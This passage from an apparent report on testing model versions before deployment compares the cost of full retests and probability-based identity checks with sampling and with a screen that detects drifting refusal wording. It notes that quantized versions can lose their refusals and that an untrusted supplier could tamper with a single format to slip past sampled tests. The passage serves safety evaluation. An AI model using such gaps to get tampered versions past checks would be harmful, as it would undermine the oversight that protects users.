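For the identity check, the chain stores the token probabilities for a few hundred prompts run in deterministic mode, then confirms that the new setup reproduces them exactly. Probabilities are a far better check than answers because almost any change in the arithmetic alters some of their digits. *Same Request, Different Answer* did this when its experiments moved to a machine with a newer driver, and two earlier runs matched in every token and probability across all 80 tasks. This check can still miss a fault that appears only at certain batch sizes, so the chain should add a short test under load.

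A full retest of one small model takes little machine time. If the 8,000 answers average 500 tokens, they total 4 million tokens. LMSYS measured roughly 1,250 tokens per second for an 8-billion-parameter model in deterministic mode on a data-centre GPU, and at that speed the retest takes under an hour. Human review takes longer, almost seven hours if a pharmacist needs to spend a minute on each of 400 answers.

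Testing is harder for a publisher that releases many versions of a model. Nikolić and colleagues note that hobbyists and companies have published hundreds of GGUF versions of a single Qwen model. Applying the chain's plan to 40 versions would require about 36 hours of machine time and 270 hours of review. Larger models and longer tasks would take far longer.

Testing only a sample of versions takes less work, but it works poorly. If 4 of the 40 versions have lost their refusals, a random sample of 10 has a 30% chance of missing all four. Testing one version at each bit width is not much better. In Kadadekar's study of Llama 3.2 1B, the usual 4-bit GGUF version was not among the nine in which refusals fell while quality held up, but the 4-bit AWQ version's refusal rate fell by 62 points. Sampling is weaker still when the supplier is untrusted, because an attacker can tamper with one format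 and leave the others clean.

Kadadekar offers a middle course, screening versions by how the wording of their refusals drifts. Stable refusals tend to open in the same few ways, and the openings became more varied in versions that lost refusals. The screen sent all ten dangerous or nearly dangerous versions to full testing and cleared 23 of the other 35. But Kadadekar tuned it on the same versions, and with only ten cases the true detection rate could be as low as 72%. The screen also needs each version's answers to harmful requests, so it saves judging and review rather than machine time.

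Full retesting is therefore the better rule for any version that an organisation ships, and the easiest way to reduce the work is to ship fewer versions. The pharmacy chain needs only one version. A publisher with 40 could screen them all, fully test the few that most people download, and label the rest as untested.
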